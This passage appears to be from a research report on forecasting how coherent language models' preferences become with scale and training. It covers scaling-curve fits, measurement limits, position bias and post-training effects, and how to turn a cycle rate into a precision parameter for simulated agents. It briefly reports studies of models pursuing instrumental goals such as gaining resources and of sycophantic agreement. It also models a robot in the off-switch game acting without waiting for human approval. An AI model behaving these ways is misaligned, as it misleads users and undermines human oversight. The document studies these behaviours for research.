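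Uncertainty about the future model's capability matters less. If the predicted index score of 80 has a standard error of 10 points, the original interval widens from ±2.0 to about ±2.2. Confusing two versions of the index could matter more, because an error of 23 points, the size of January's drop in the top score, would change the predicted cycle rate by a factor of about 3.3.

### Curves that agree on the data and part beyond it

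The worked forecast assumes that the logarithm of the cycle rate keeps falling along a straight line. Several other curves are plausible. In the formulas below, c is the cycle rate and x is the capability index.

- A line in log cycle rate, log c = a − bx, as in the worked forecast.
- A logistic curve, c = c₀ + (0.25 − c₀)/(1 + exp(k(x − m))). It starts at 25%, the rate for random choices, and levels off at c₀. If the researcher estimates c₀ from the data, this is equivalent to giving a coherence score a free ceiling, which may be below 100%.
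- A power law with a floor, c = E + A × C^(−α), where C is training compute and E is the floor.
- A curve with a break, where the slope changes at some level of capability.

These forms are closely related. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a power law with no floor is the same as a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the cycle rate. A logistic curve with a lower limit of zero approaches such a line once the rate is far below 25%. The forecasts differ mainly because of the floor and the break.

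The table continues the illustrative example. All six curves pass through 2.8% at an index of 15 and 1% at 35. The power law assumes that the index is proportional to log compute.

| Curve | Index 15 | Index 35 | Index 55 | Index 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in log cycle rate | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.10% |
| Logistic, lower limit 0 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.34% | 0.09% |
| Logistic, lower limit 0.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.43% | 0.25% |
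| Power law, floor 0.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| Line that becomes flat at 57 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.32% |
| Line whose slope doubles at 57 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.03% |

At an index of 55, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of 1.3. Individual models typically differ from the trend by a factor of about 2.4, so 20 models are too few to show which curve is right. At 80, the curves differ by a factor of about ten. Both broken lines match the first line throughout the sample, which ends at 57, so more data from that range couldn't rule them out.

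All six forecasts still fall between 0.01% and 1%. For a single model at this distance, scatter matters more than the choice of curve, but for the average of many models, the choice of curve matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty in the line.

A floor above zero is plausible. Some options may be almost tied, for example, or a model may occasionally misread a question for reasons unrelated to its capability. But the floor is hard to estimate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the slope. In the table, the power law has a higher floor than the line, offset by a steeper initial fall. A limit that fits existing models may also change later. Zhang and colleagues found that some benchmarks quickly reach a stable ceiling that depends on model size, while the ceiling in mathematics has risen over time.

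Researchers who forecast training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, face the same ambiguity even when they agree on the formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied a formula with a floor and two power-law terms, one for model size in parameters and one for the amount of data. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other values of the formula's constants that fitted at least as well. The alternatives implied amounts of compute for reaching the same loss that differed by factors ranging from 14 to 146.

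Some of this came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization doesn't always solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits to artificial data were both within 1% of the lowest possible error. Yet when the fits were extended to 300 times the training range, their estimates of the compute needed differed by a factor of 74.6.

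These factors measure the horizontal distance between curves, which is large when the curves are nearly flat. In the table, the first line reaches a cycle rate of 0.25% at an index of about 62, while the power law with a floor reaches it at about 82. A simulation needs the vertical distance, and their forecasts for an index of 80 differ by a factor of only 2.6. For either distance, Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy works, which is to report the range of predictions from every fit that is nearly as good as the best one.

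### How well have scaling projections worked?

No published study appears to have projected preference coherence and checked the projection against later models. The best available evidence comes from projections of benchmark accuracy, and it is mixed.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

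Seemingly minor details also changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models followed a clean curve and another's did not. The teams' methods differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test, one set of models showed no trend because its range of training loss was too narrow. One of the two datasets included only models of up to a billion parameters, so the 39% figure may not apply to frontier models, but it is still a reason to check that a coherence measure follows a regular trend before projecting it forward.

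*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves can describe every task. On 66 tasks, logistic curves missed models' accuracy by an average of 3.56 percentage points, while a neural network trained on other models' records missed by 1.99. Either error would be tolerable for a score that can range from 25% to 100%, but an error of two points would make a forecast worthless for a cycle rate near 0.1%. A researcher should therefore judge coherence forecasts by their error on a log scale.

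Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results using thousands of models. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, in three rounds that ended in March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the boundary in the earliest round.

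Zhang and colleagues found that a simple logistic curve predicted newer models slightly better than a more flexible curve. Averaged over six benchmarks, the logistic curve missed the target share by 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for the flexible curve and 3.6 points for a constant that ignored compute. But they tested only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so their result supports applying a curve to newer models of a familiar size, which is easier than projecting to larger ones. The result also concerns the best scores that developers can expect, and 20 models are far too few to estimate such a boundary for coherence.

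An older debate about "emergence" concerned abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models performed near chance. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a different metric could make some of these jumps gradual. Lourie and colleagues note that later work found that other jumps persisted.

The choice of metric similarly affects how a trend in the cycle rate appears. For three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the cycle rate falls from 25% to 12.7%, 2.8%, 0.45% and 0.06% as choice precision rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1. The rate appears to drop sharply and then level off on a linear scale, but it keeps falling visibly on a log scale.

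### What a cycle rate near zero can hide

A measure is saturated when scores are so close to its limit that it no longer separates models. How close that is depends on the size of the test. The study by Wang and colleagues used 2,400 Quora triples from 20 separate groups of ten questions, and a single cycle among those triples gives a rate of 0.04%.

Even one inconsistent answer can move the result by more than that. Suppose a model follows a perfect ranking except for one answer. That answer creates no cycles if it concerns two neighbouring questions in the ranking, but eight if it concerns the first and last of ten, because each question between them completes a cycle. One inconsistent answer can therefore produce any rate from zero to 0.33%, and the design can't reliably distinguish rates much below 0.1%.

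This test would find two or three cycles on average at the forecast rate of 0.1%, and usually none at 0.01%. Zero has no logarithm, so a researcher who fits a line to log rates must drop any AI model with no observed cycles or assign it an arbitrary small rate. Dropping these models removes the most coherent systems from the trend. A better method is to fit the counts themselves with a statistical model that allows for zeros. Even then, finding no cycles in 2,400 independent triples would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%, and triples that share a pair of questions are not independent.

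The models with the fewest cycles also tend to have the most influence on the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that a prediction from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the measurements. For a forecast at an index of 80, each of the two models at 57 has a weight of 0.29, while a model at 37 has about 0.08. If chance doubled the measured cycle rate of one of the top models, the forecast would rise by 22%.

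Llama 3.1 8B, at the bottom of the sample, has a weight of −0.19, so doubling its cycle rate would lower the forecast cycle rate by 12%. If a weak model produces cycles because it misunderstands the format, those cycles therefore make future models look more coherent.

Averaging repeated answers can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model has three equally spaced options and picks the better of two neighbours 80% of the time. If it answers each question once, it will produce a cycle in about 7.5% of triples. If the researcher asks each question nine times and keeps the majority answer, the rate drops to about 0.05%, even though the model is just as noisy. The higher rate is the one to use when simulating single decisions, because it describes an agent that acts on its first answer. Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated answers, while Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the observed choices,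 so the two groups' cycle rates belong on separate trend lines.

Accuracy tests can hide inconsistency too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the best and worst of the five therefore grew from about 2 percentage points to about 12.

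A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. The study's percentages don't transfer to preferences, because it measures accuracy and errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

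The scoring method does transfer to preference studies, which could count a triple as consistent only if the model's choices are transitive in every repetition and wording. If a model produces a cycle in 0.45% of triples per attempt, about 7% of triples will contain at least one cycle in 16 independent attempts. This stricter score distinguishes between models that look almost perfect on one attempt, but it requires 16 times as many questions.

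### Making the test harder

A saturated test can detect further changes in coherence if its options are closer in utility. An agent with a choice precision of 10, choosing among three options whose utilities are 1 apart, produces about four cycles in a billion triples, too few to measure. If the utilities are 0.1 apart, the same agent produces cycles in 12.7% of triples.

All models should be given the same close pairs. If the researcher selects pairs that are close according to each model's own fitted utilities, more consistent models will get harder questions, and the trend may disappear for that reason alone. The researcher can instead choose pairs whose average ratings across many models are similar. This is feasible because models tend to rank options alike, but a pair that is close on average may still be easy for a particular model.

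*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, benchmarks so hard that small models score zero. It gives models hints of varying strength and fits one curve to accuracy as a function of model scale and hint level. The forecast for the original benchmark is the curve's value with no hint. A preference study could vary the gap between options in the same way. It would measure cycles where they are common, fit their rate as a function of capability and gap, and calculate the rate for wider gaps. That calculation relies on a random utility model, so the researcher should first check that the model describes the choices well.

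More triples also help, and one large group of questions yields more triples per comparison than many small groups. Comparing every pair among 85 questions takes 3,570 comparisons and yields 98,770 triples. That is four times as many comparisons as Wang and colleagues used for Quora questions, but 41 times as many triples. At a cycle rate of 0.01%, the researcher could expect about ten cycles. Because the triples overlap heavily, precision improves less than it would with the same number of independent triples, and the error estimate should come from resampling whole questions.

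To test whether a curve holds outside the data, the researcher should fit it to older models and predict newer ones, because better measurement cannot show this. Foundations of the Scaling Law recommends a similar check with held-out scales, and Hinted Scaling Laws refits its curve on only the smallest models before testing it on larger ones. The researcher should record the direction of each error and how many of the newer models fall inside their 95% intervals.

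Wang and colleagues have published their data, so a small version of this test is already possible. Nine of their models score 27 or below and the other eleven score 37 or above. Predicting the stronger group from the weaker one would be a very hard test, because a score of 57 is about seven standard deviations above the weaker group's mean. An easier test would fit each curve to the 16 models that score 47 or below and predict the remaining four. Four models are enough to rule out a badly wrong curve but too few to choose between two reasonable ones, so the forecast should include every curve that passes.

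## Does scale cause the trend, or does training?

The trends so far relate coherence to size, capability or release date, but other things changed too. Newer and larger models usually receive more post-training, many of them reason before they answer, and some learn from other models' outputs (distillation). If one of these raised coherence, the trend would still look like an effect of scale, and a projection based on scale would go wrong once developers trained models differently.

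The most capable models in Wang and colleagues' sample could all reason before answering, while the least capable could not. The correlation between reasoning and capability in the sample is about 0.55, so part of the fall in the cycle rate could come from reasoning. That part would be a one-off gain, because developers can't add reasoning to a model that already has it.

### Graded versions of the same outcome

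In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar tested the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They took outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a set of seven that they call a ladder. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to feeling happier than ever before for the same length of time. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed.

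Each model then chose between every version and 30 fixed comparison statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. The researchers asked each question 20 times, half in each order, at temperature 0. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one comparison statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome gets better, and a model's strict monotonicity is the share of its curves that pass.

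Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% over 16 configurations, which included some models both with and without reasoning. It ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had no post-training, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't apply that ranking consistently to other choices. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose a person's ordinary happiness over the alligator's life less often than it chose a milder happiness over it.

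Some of these failures are preference cycles, where a model prefers, for example, the fifth version to the alligator, the alligator to the sixth version, and the sixth version to the fifth. But a curve that falls from 90% to 80% also fails, even though the model still usually prefers both versions to the alligator. That violates strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle of majority choices, so these scores can't go on the same trend line as cycle rates.

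### Is the test too strict?

Noise alone could make a coherent model fail the test. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing the ladder outcome rises from 20% to 80% in steps of ten percentage points. If its 20 answers at each step are independent, the observed curve will pass only about 19% of the time. The real test is less noisy, because models at temperature 0 mostly repeat their answers, and Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1.

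The researchers call the test "deliberately unforgiving" and use two other measures to interpret it. The first fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, and calculates how much of the variation that curve explains. This isotonic R² averaged 0.93, so most curves had a clear overall direction despite local reversals. The second tests for a rising trend, which was statistically significant for 77.2% of curves. The researchers conclude that models respond to how good an outcome is but fail to keep the versions in order.

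The paper also argues that random noise would affect all topics equally, while the failures cluster in particular ones. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. This argument is weak because those two topics have only four and three ladders, and noise has more effect where the options are close in value. A better check would count only reversals too large for chance to explain. The paper defines such a count but leaves it out of its results tables.

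Some ladders may also have steps so small that models can't distinguish neighbouring versions, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. In one part of the audit, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was a clean improvement. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed eligible.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve never falls and so passes. Opus 4.6 has the highest scores, but its average curves are notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of them rise significantly, the lowest share in the study. Across the 16 configurations, the correlation between strict monotonicity and the share of significantly rising curves is about −0.54. A high score can therefore mean that a model orders outcomes well, or that it always gives the same answer when the comparison is lopsided. Always giving the same answer can be perfectly coherent, but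 it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a closer choice.

### Size and reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models

The ladder study tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off, so its results can separate the effect of size from that of reasoning. The trend in the table never levels off or reverses.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 points |
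| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 points |

If a researcher had data only for Nano without reasoning and the standard model with reasoning, coherence would appear to rise by 33.3 points with size. The difference is 16.0 points when reasoning is off for both models and 0.4 points when it is on for both. Projecting one more size increase of the same kind would give a forecast of 91.9% from the mixed comparison and 59.0% from the comparison with reasoning on.

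Even the 16.0 points are doubtful evidence for an effect of size, because Mini outscores the larger standard model in both columns. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Reasoning had much less effect outside this family. It raised strict monotonicity by 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 points for Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered it by 8.8 points for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The runs with reasoning also used a different prompt, with an instruction to think the question through before answering, so the gains may partly reflect the new prompt. The GPT-5.4 results are good evidence that reasoning can produce an apparent scale trend, but they don't show how large the effect of reasoning is in general.

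### Position bias

Reasoning could reduce cycles by making models less sensitive to the order of the options. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option will produce cycles in a quarter of triples, whatever it prefers. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. The table shows the average size of the bias and how often a model with that bias would pick its favoured position if it liked both options equally.

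| Task | Models that reason | Models that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 94 points (63%) | 230 points (79%) |
| GDPval work tasks | 101 points (64%) | 417 points (92%) |

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest bias, 964 points towards the first option on GDPval tasks, which corresponds to odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is slightly above the sample's average capability, but it had a bias of 639 points towards the second option when it ran without reasoning.

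When Wang and colleagues removed models with a bias of at least 200 points, they got the weaker correlations in the previous section, −0.60 for Quora questions and −0.25 for GDPval tasks. The GDPval correlation is not statistically significant. They still prefer the results with all models included, because they consider a model with intransitive choices incoherent whether the cause is position bias or an inconsistent utility function.

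That is a reasonable way to describe how models behave, and a rival could exploit either kind of inconsistency. But a projection also has to account for the cause of the trend. If the trend comes from declining position bias, it must level off once the bias is gone. A researcher can also cancel much of the bias by asking every question in both orders. It would be safer to project position bias separately from the inconsistency that remains after this correction.

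Removing the biased models doesn't isolate the effect of capability either. All six models removed from the Quora analysis ran without reasoning, as did six of the seven removed from the GDPval analysis. The Quora correlation of −0.60 therefore comes from eleven models that ran with reasoning and only three that ran without it.

The published data would allow a more direct check by calculating the correlation between capability and the log cycle rate while holding reasoning constant. The result depends on how strongly reasoning correlates with the log cycle rate. If that correlation is −0.5, the correlation with capability weakens from −0.67 to about −0.55. If it is −0.7, the correlation with capability weakens to about −0.48. In either case, some of the trend would remain, but a projection based on it would be flatter and less certain.

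### Post-training at a fixed size

The most striking evidence that post-training has an effect comes from GLM-4.5. Strict monotonicity is 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base and 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, its post-trained version, with reasoning off. On its website, *Incoherent Values?* interprets this as support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters and that post-training selects from them.

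Part of the gap may come from measurement, because the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities and the other models from their written answers. Suppose the probability of choosing the ladder outcome falls from 0.90 to 0.89 between two versions. At temperature 0, a model will give the same answer both times and the curve will pass, but a score based on the probabilities could record a fall. The base model's curves rose significantly in 87.4% of cases, which suggests a generally sensible ordering with many small reversals.

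Base models also aren't specifically trained to answer questions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) encountered the same problem when it compared base and instruction-tuned models as judges of text. Instruction tuning may teach a model about the subject, but it also teaches the model to act as a judge, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects. The GLM gap could likewise reflect new preferences or just a new ability to express them.

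Comparisons between post-trained models avoid some of these problems. Qwen3 14B with its official post-training scored 65.3 on the 100-point preference-strength scale of Nutter and colleagues. For another experiment, they trained the same base model on some extra text and then did their own post-training on 200,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. That version scored 17.6. The 47.7-point difference between these two models of the same size is more than twice the difference between the official Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B.

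The short post-training also produced a much less capable model. It averaged 38% on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use, while the official version averaged 81% on a similar set. A capability index would therefore reflect at least some of this effect of post-training, but parameter count would reflect none of it.

Nutter and colleagues also tested two versions of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, that its developer built from the same starting point. The Instruct version scored 61.3 for preference strength, and the Think version, which was trained to reason, scored 33.2. The Think version did better on five of six capability measures, so lower capability probably doesn't explain its lower preference score. But it gave odd answers to questions about whether well-known people and things are real, and the researchers suspect a problem with its chat format. They warn against comparing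 the two versions on those questions. The same problem may also have lowered the Think version's preference score.

The main experiment gives stronger causal evidence, because it changes how a given model is trained and measures the result. Nutter and colleagues trained models on artificial documents describing new habits, such as a concern for animal welfare, to instill those habits. They did this in two ways. The usual method is to train the post-trained model on the documents. Their alternative, grafting, is to train the base model on them and then add the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. The table shows preference strength.

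| Model | Before | Usual method | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 61.3 | 31.9 to 44.2 | 63.4 |

The usual method cut preference strength by about half in Qwen and Llama. Grafting used the same documents but reduced it less in every case, so the loss depends on the training stage as well as the documents' content. The largest of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lost the least, but it was tested with only one habit and one training run.

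A small research team at Arcadia Alignment reports a similar pattern in *your model organisms might be fried*. Within a model family, more capable models had stronger preferences. Narrow fine-tuning then reduced preference strength at every size tested, though weaker models lost less because they started with weaker preferences. The team suspects, but has not tested, that heavy post-training after instruction tuning might also erode coherence. If so, the trend could reverse as developers do more of that training.

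The kind of training data also seems to matter. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves more often when asked the same question repeatedly. Adding more reasoning to the training answers did not fully fix this, but mixing in unrelated, harmless examples restored coherence in the models where the researchers tried it. Commercial post-training uses broad data, so any accidental loss of coherence would probably be smaller than the loss from narrow fine-tuning.

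### The order of training stages

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared five training methods using the same models and data. They used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions to create the training data. All five methods began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. One method ended there, while the other four added direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of reinforcement learning, or both in either order. In DPO, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

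On questions covered by the training data, every training route made the models' answers more one-sided than the data. The size of this effect depended more on the route than on the model or the groups. It was smallest when DPO came before reinforcement learning, and clearly larger when the order was reversed. DPO also made models highly confident in their answers for every mixture.

These results concern which side a model takes, so they don't measure coherence directly. But a model that becomes more confident will usually give steadier answers, which raises its choice precision even if its size stays the same. A developer that switched training methods could therefore shift the coherence trend unintentionally. In these results, reasoning instead kept answers close to the proportions in the data, so it doesn't always make a model more decisive.

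Researchers would need to measure coherence repeatedly during training to see when it appears. No published study appears to have done this for the cycle rate. Chawla and colleagues tested only finished models, and Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare. Nutter and colleagues came closest. They measured preference strength at three stages of OLMo 3 Instruct and five of OLMo 3 Think, but they used the measurements as a baseline for grafting and did not study how preference strength changed between stages.

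Other behaviour can rise and then fall during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave 76 tasks to successive training checkpoints of OLMo 3 and measured how often responses pursued instrumental goals, meaning goals such as gaining resources that are useful for almost any purpose. The rate rose from 25% after supervised fine-tuning to 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell below 25% by the end of training. If coherence changed in the same way, two models of equal size could get very different scores only because their developers stopped training at different points.

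### Learning from other models

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain why GPT-5.4 Mini is more coherent than the standard model. A small model trained on a larger one's answers might learn a cleaner version of the larger model's preferences, without the conflicts in the original training text. The study doesn't compare models trained with and without distillation, so this is a conjecture.

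There is better evidence that distillation can transfer the preferences themselves. Liu and colleagues used their post-trained Llama 3.1 8B models to teach three smaller models. The students acquired their teachers' leanings even when the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

Models can also learn from other models without being formally distilled from them. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for OLMo 3 included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after the DPO stage as before it.

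When a small model is distilled from a larger one, its coherence may partly reflect the larger model's size. Small models would then look too coherent for their size, which would flatten the measured trend and understate the effect of scale. Distillation can therefore bias a projection in the opposite direction from reasoning, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel.

### Is coherence a by-product of capability?

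To choose consistently, a model has to understand both options, follow the answer format and ignore irrelevant details such as which option comes first. Improving these skills would reduce cycles in the model's choices even if its preferences did not change. If this fully explained the trend, a simulation could set coherence from capability alone.

The ladder study gives some support to this idea. When GPT-5.4 models chose between two versions of the same outcome, accuracy rose with model size, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0% without reasoning and from 98.5% to 99.2% to 99.4% with it. Recognizing that intense happiness is better than mild happiness is close to a test of understanding. Strict monotonicity also requires trade-offs between different kinds of outcome, and on that measure the largest model no longer scored highest. Greater capability may therefore keep improving the part of coherence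 that depends on comprehension, but not the part that depends on stable trade-offs.

Capability also leaves much of the variation unexplained. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the Intelligence Index accounts for about 45% of the variation in the log cycle rate on Quora questions. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test accounts for about 67%, though only among the 15 models with a score on that test. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, and some may reflect differences in training.

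The fine-tuning experiments show more directly that capability and coherence don't always change together. When Nutter and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents by the usual method, its average capability score fell from 78.6% to 72.7%, while its preference strength fell by half. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) gives an even clearer example from models that answer questions about images, where fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.8 points but also raised a measure of contradictions among the models' probabilities from 14.8 to 19.3. That study measured probabilities, not preferences, but it shows that training for correct answers can make a model less consistent.

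So a coherence score seems to contain information that a capability score lacks, but nobody appears to have tested whether this information is useful for simulations. A researcher could take models of similar capability and check whether the more coherent ones lose less money to a trader or stick more closely to one goal in a long task. If they did neither, measuring capability would be enough for simulations.

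A model's preferences are even harder to predict from its base weights. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared their preferences over 15 outcomes and found a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's preferences correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three unrelated models. A simulation that projects coherence from scale still has to get the agent's goals from another source.

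### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the effects of scale and training, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could train base models of four sizes on the same text, then post-train two copies of each with the same procedure, one on data written by people and the other on answers from a larger model. If they saved all eight copies after each stage of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) and tested every saved version with reasoning on and off, they would have 48 measurements.

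All 48 tests should use the same options, present them in both orders and score them the same way, which would avoid the problem with the GLM comparison. The analysis should also allow the effect of size to depend on reasoning. In the GPT-5.4 results, moving from Nano to the standard model added 16.0 points without reasoning and almost none with it, so one average effect of size would be wrong for both settings. The researchers would need to repeat each training run at least once with a different random seed to measure how much scores vary by chance.

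The ladder study cost about $160 per configuration, so testing 48 configurations would cost less than $8,000, which is cheap compared with training them. A smaller version could use existing models such as OLMo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters and has public checkpoints from several stages of post-training. Two sizes are too few to fit a curve, but they could show whether a stage of post-training changes coherence more than the increase in size does.

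Until someone runs such an experiment, a projection should at least be based on models tested under conditions similar to those in which the future system will operate. If that system will reason before acting, the researcher should fit the trend only to models tested with reasoning on. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, that leaves eleven models with index scores from 24 to 57, so the prediction interval will be wider. The researcher should also make a second forecast in which post-training changes and coherence levels off or falls, because the present data don't rule that out.

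## How does a projected score become a setting in a simulated agent?

The forecasts so far predict a cycle rate, such as 0.1% for a future model, but a simulated agent that chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula needs a value for choice precision, λ. Researchers can use the formula to convert the cycle rate into λ, but only if they also know how far apart the options are in utility.

### From cycle rate to choice precision

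Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2d, d and 0, and an agent chooses once from each pair. Let p be the probability that it picks the better of two neighbours (A over B, or B over C), and q the probability that it picks A over C:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), q = 1/(1 + exp(−2λd)).

The agent's choices form a cycle if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which has probability p²(1 − q). They also form a cycle if it makes all three choices the other way round, which has probability (1 − p)²q. Under the logistic rule these two probabilities are equal. The odds p/(1 − p) are exp(λd), the odds q/(1 − q) are exp(2λd), and the second is the square of the first. The cycle rate is therefore

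c = 2p²(1 − q).

| λd | Picks the better neighbour | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.45% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.065% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0012% |

When λd is large, p is close to 1 and 1 − q is close to exp(−2λd). The cycle rate c is then about 2exp(−2λd), which gives λd ≈ ½ ln(2/c). Each further increase of 1 in λd divides the cycle rate by about 7.4, so its logarithm falls linearly as precision rises.

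A straight line in log cycle rate therefore implies that precision grows by about the same amount for each point of capability. In the illustrative forecast, λd rises from 2.0 at an index of 15 to 2.6 at 35, 3.1 at 55 and 3.8 at 80. If precision instead grew by the same percentage every 20 points, starting from the same values at 15 and 35, λd would reach about 4.5 at an index of 80, and the cycle rate there would be 0.02% instead of 0.1%. If the cycle rate had a floor of 0.2%, λd would never exceed about 3.4.

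The conversion also narrows the forecast's uncertainty. The interval for a single model's cycle rate ran from 0.01% to 1%, which corresponds to values of λd from 4.9 down to 2.6. If the spacing is fixed, this hundredfold range in the cycle rate becomes a less than twofold range in precision.

### The spacing of the options

The formula gives λd, so the λ that a cycle rate implies depends on how far apart the options are. The table shows the precision that each cycle rate implies for three sets of options.

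| Cycle rate | Options at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Options at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | Options drawn at random between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 26 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 7.6 | 38 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 49 | 221 |

The last column is the closest to how researchers measure cycle rates. Mazeika and colleagues drew triples at random from their outcomes, so some triples contained three nearly tied options and others contained options that were far apart. A precise agent produces cycles almost only when all three options are nearly tied. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of triples whose options all lie within about 1/λ of each other is proportional to 1/λ² when λ is large, and the average cycle rate over all triples is roughly 4.9/λ².

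With randomly spaced options, a straight line in log cycle rate implies that precision grows by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount. The converted forecast is also much less certain than with fixed spacing, because a hundredfold range in the cycle rate corresponds to a tenfold range in precision. A researcher who applied the fixed-spacing formula to a published cycle rate could therefore get both the precision and its uncertainty badly wrong.

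This can matter a lot in the off-switch game, where waiting for the human's decision was worth 0.40 more to the robot than either alternative. Suppose the robot's utilities are on the scale used in the table and its cycle rate is 0.1%. If that rate came from options with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the robot acts without waiting about 4% of the time. If it came from options with utilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the robot does so about once in 4 million decisions. If it came from randomly drawn options, the robot practically never does.

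Choice data alone cannot determine the scale. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, note that multiplying all the costs and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so they report only ratios between costs. A simulation's designer can set the scale by including in the survey a pair of outcomes that also occurs in the simulation. Suppose a model picks "the task is finished" over "the task is abandoned" 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so λ times the utility gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the simulation values a finished task at 10 points more than an abandoned one, λ should be 0.22 per point.

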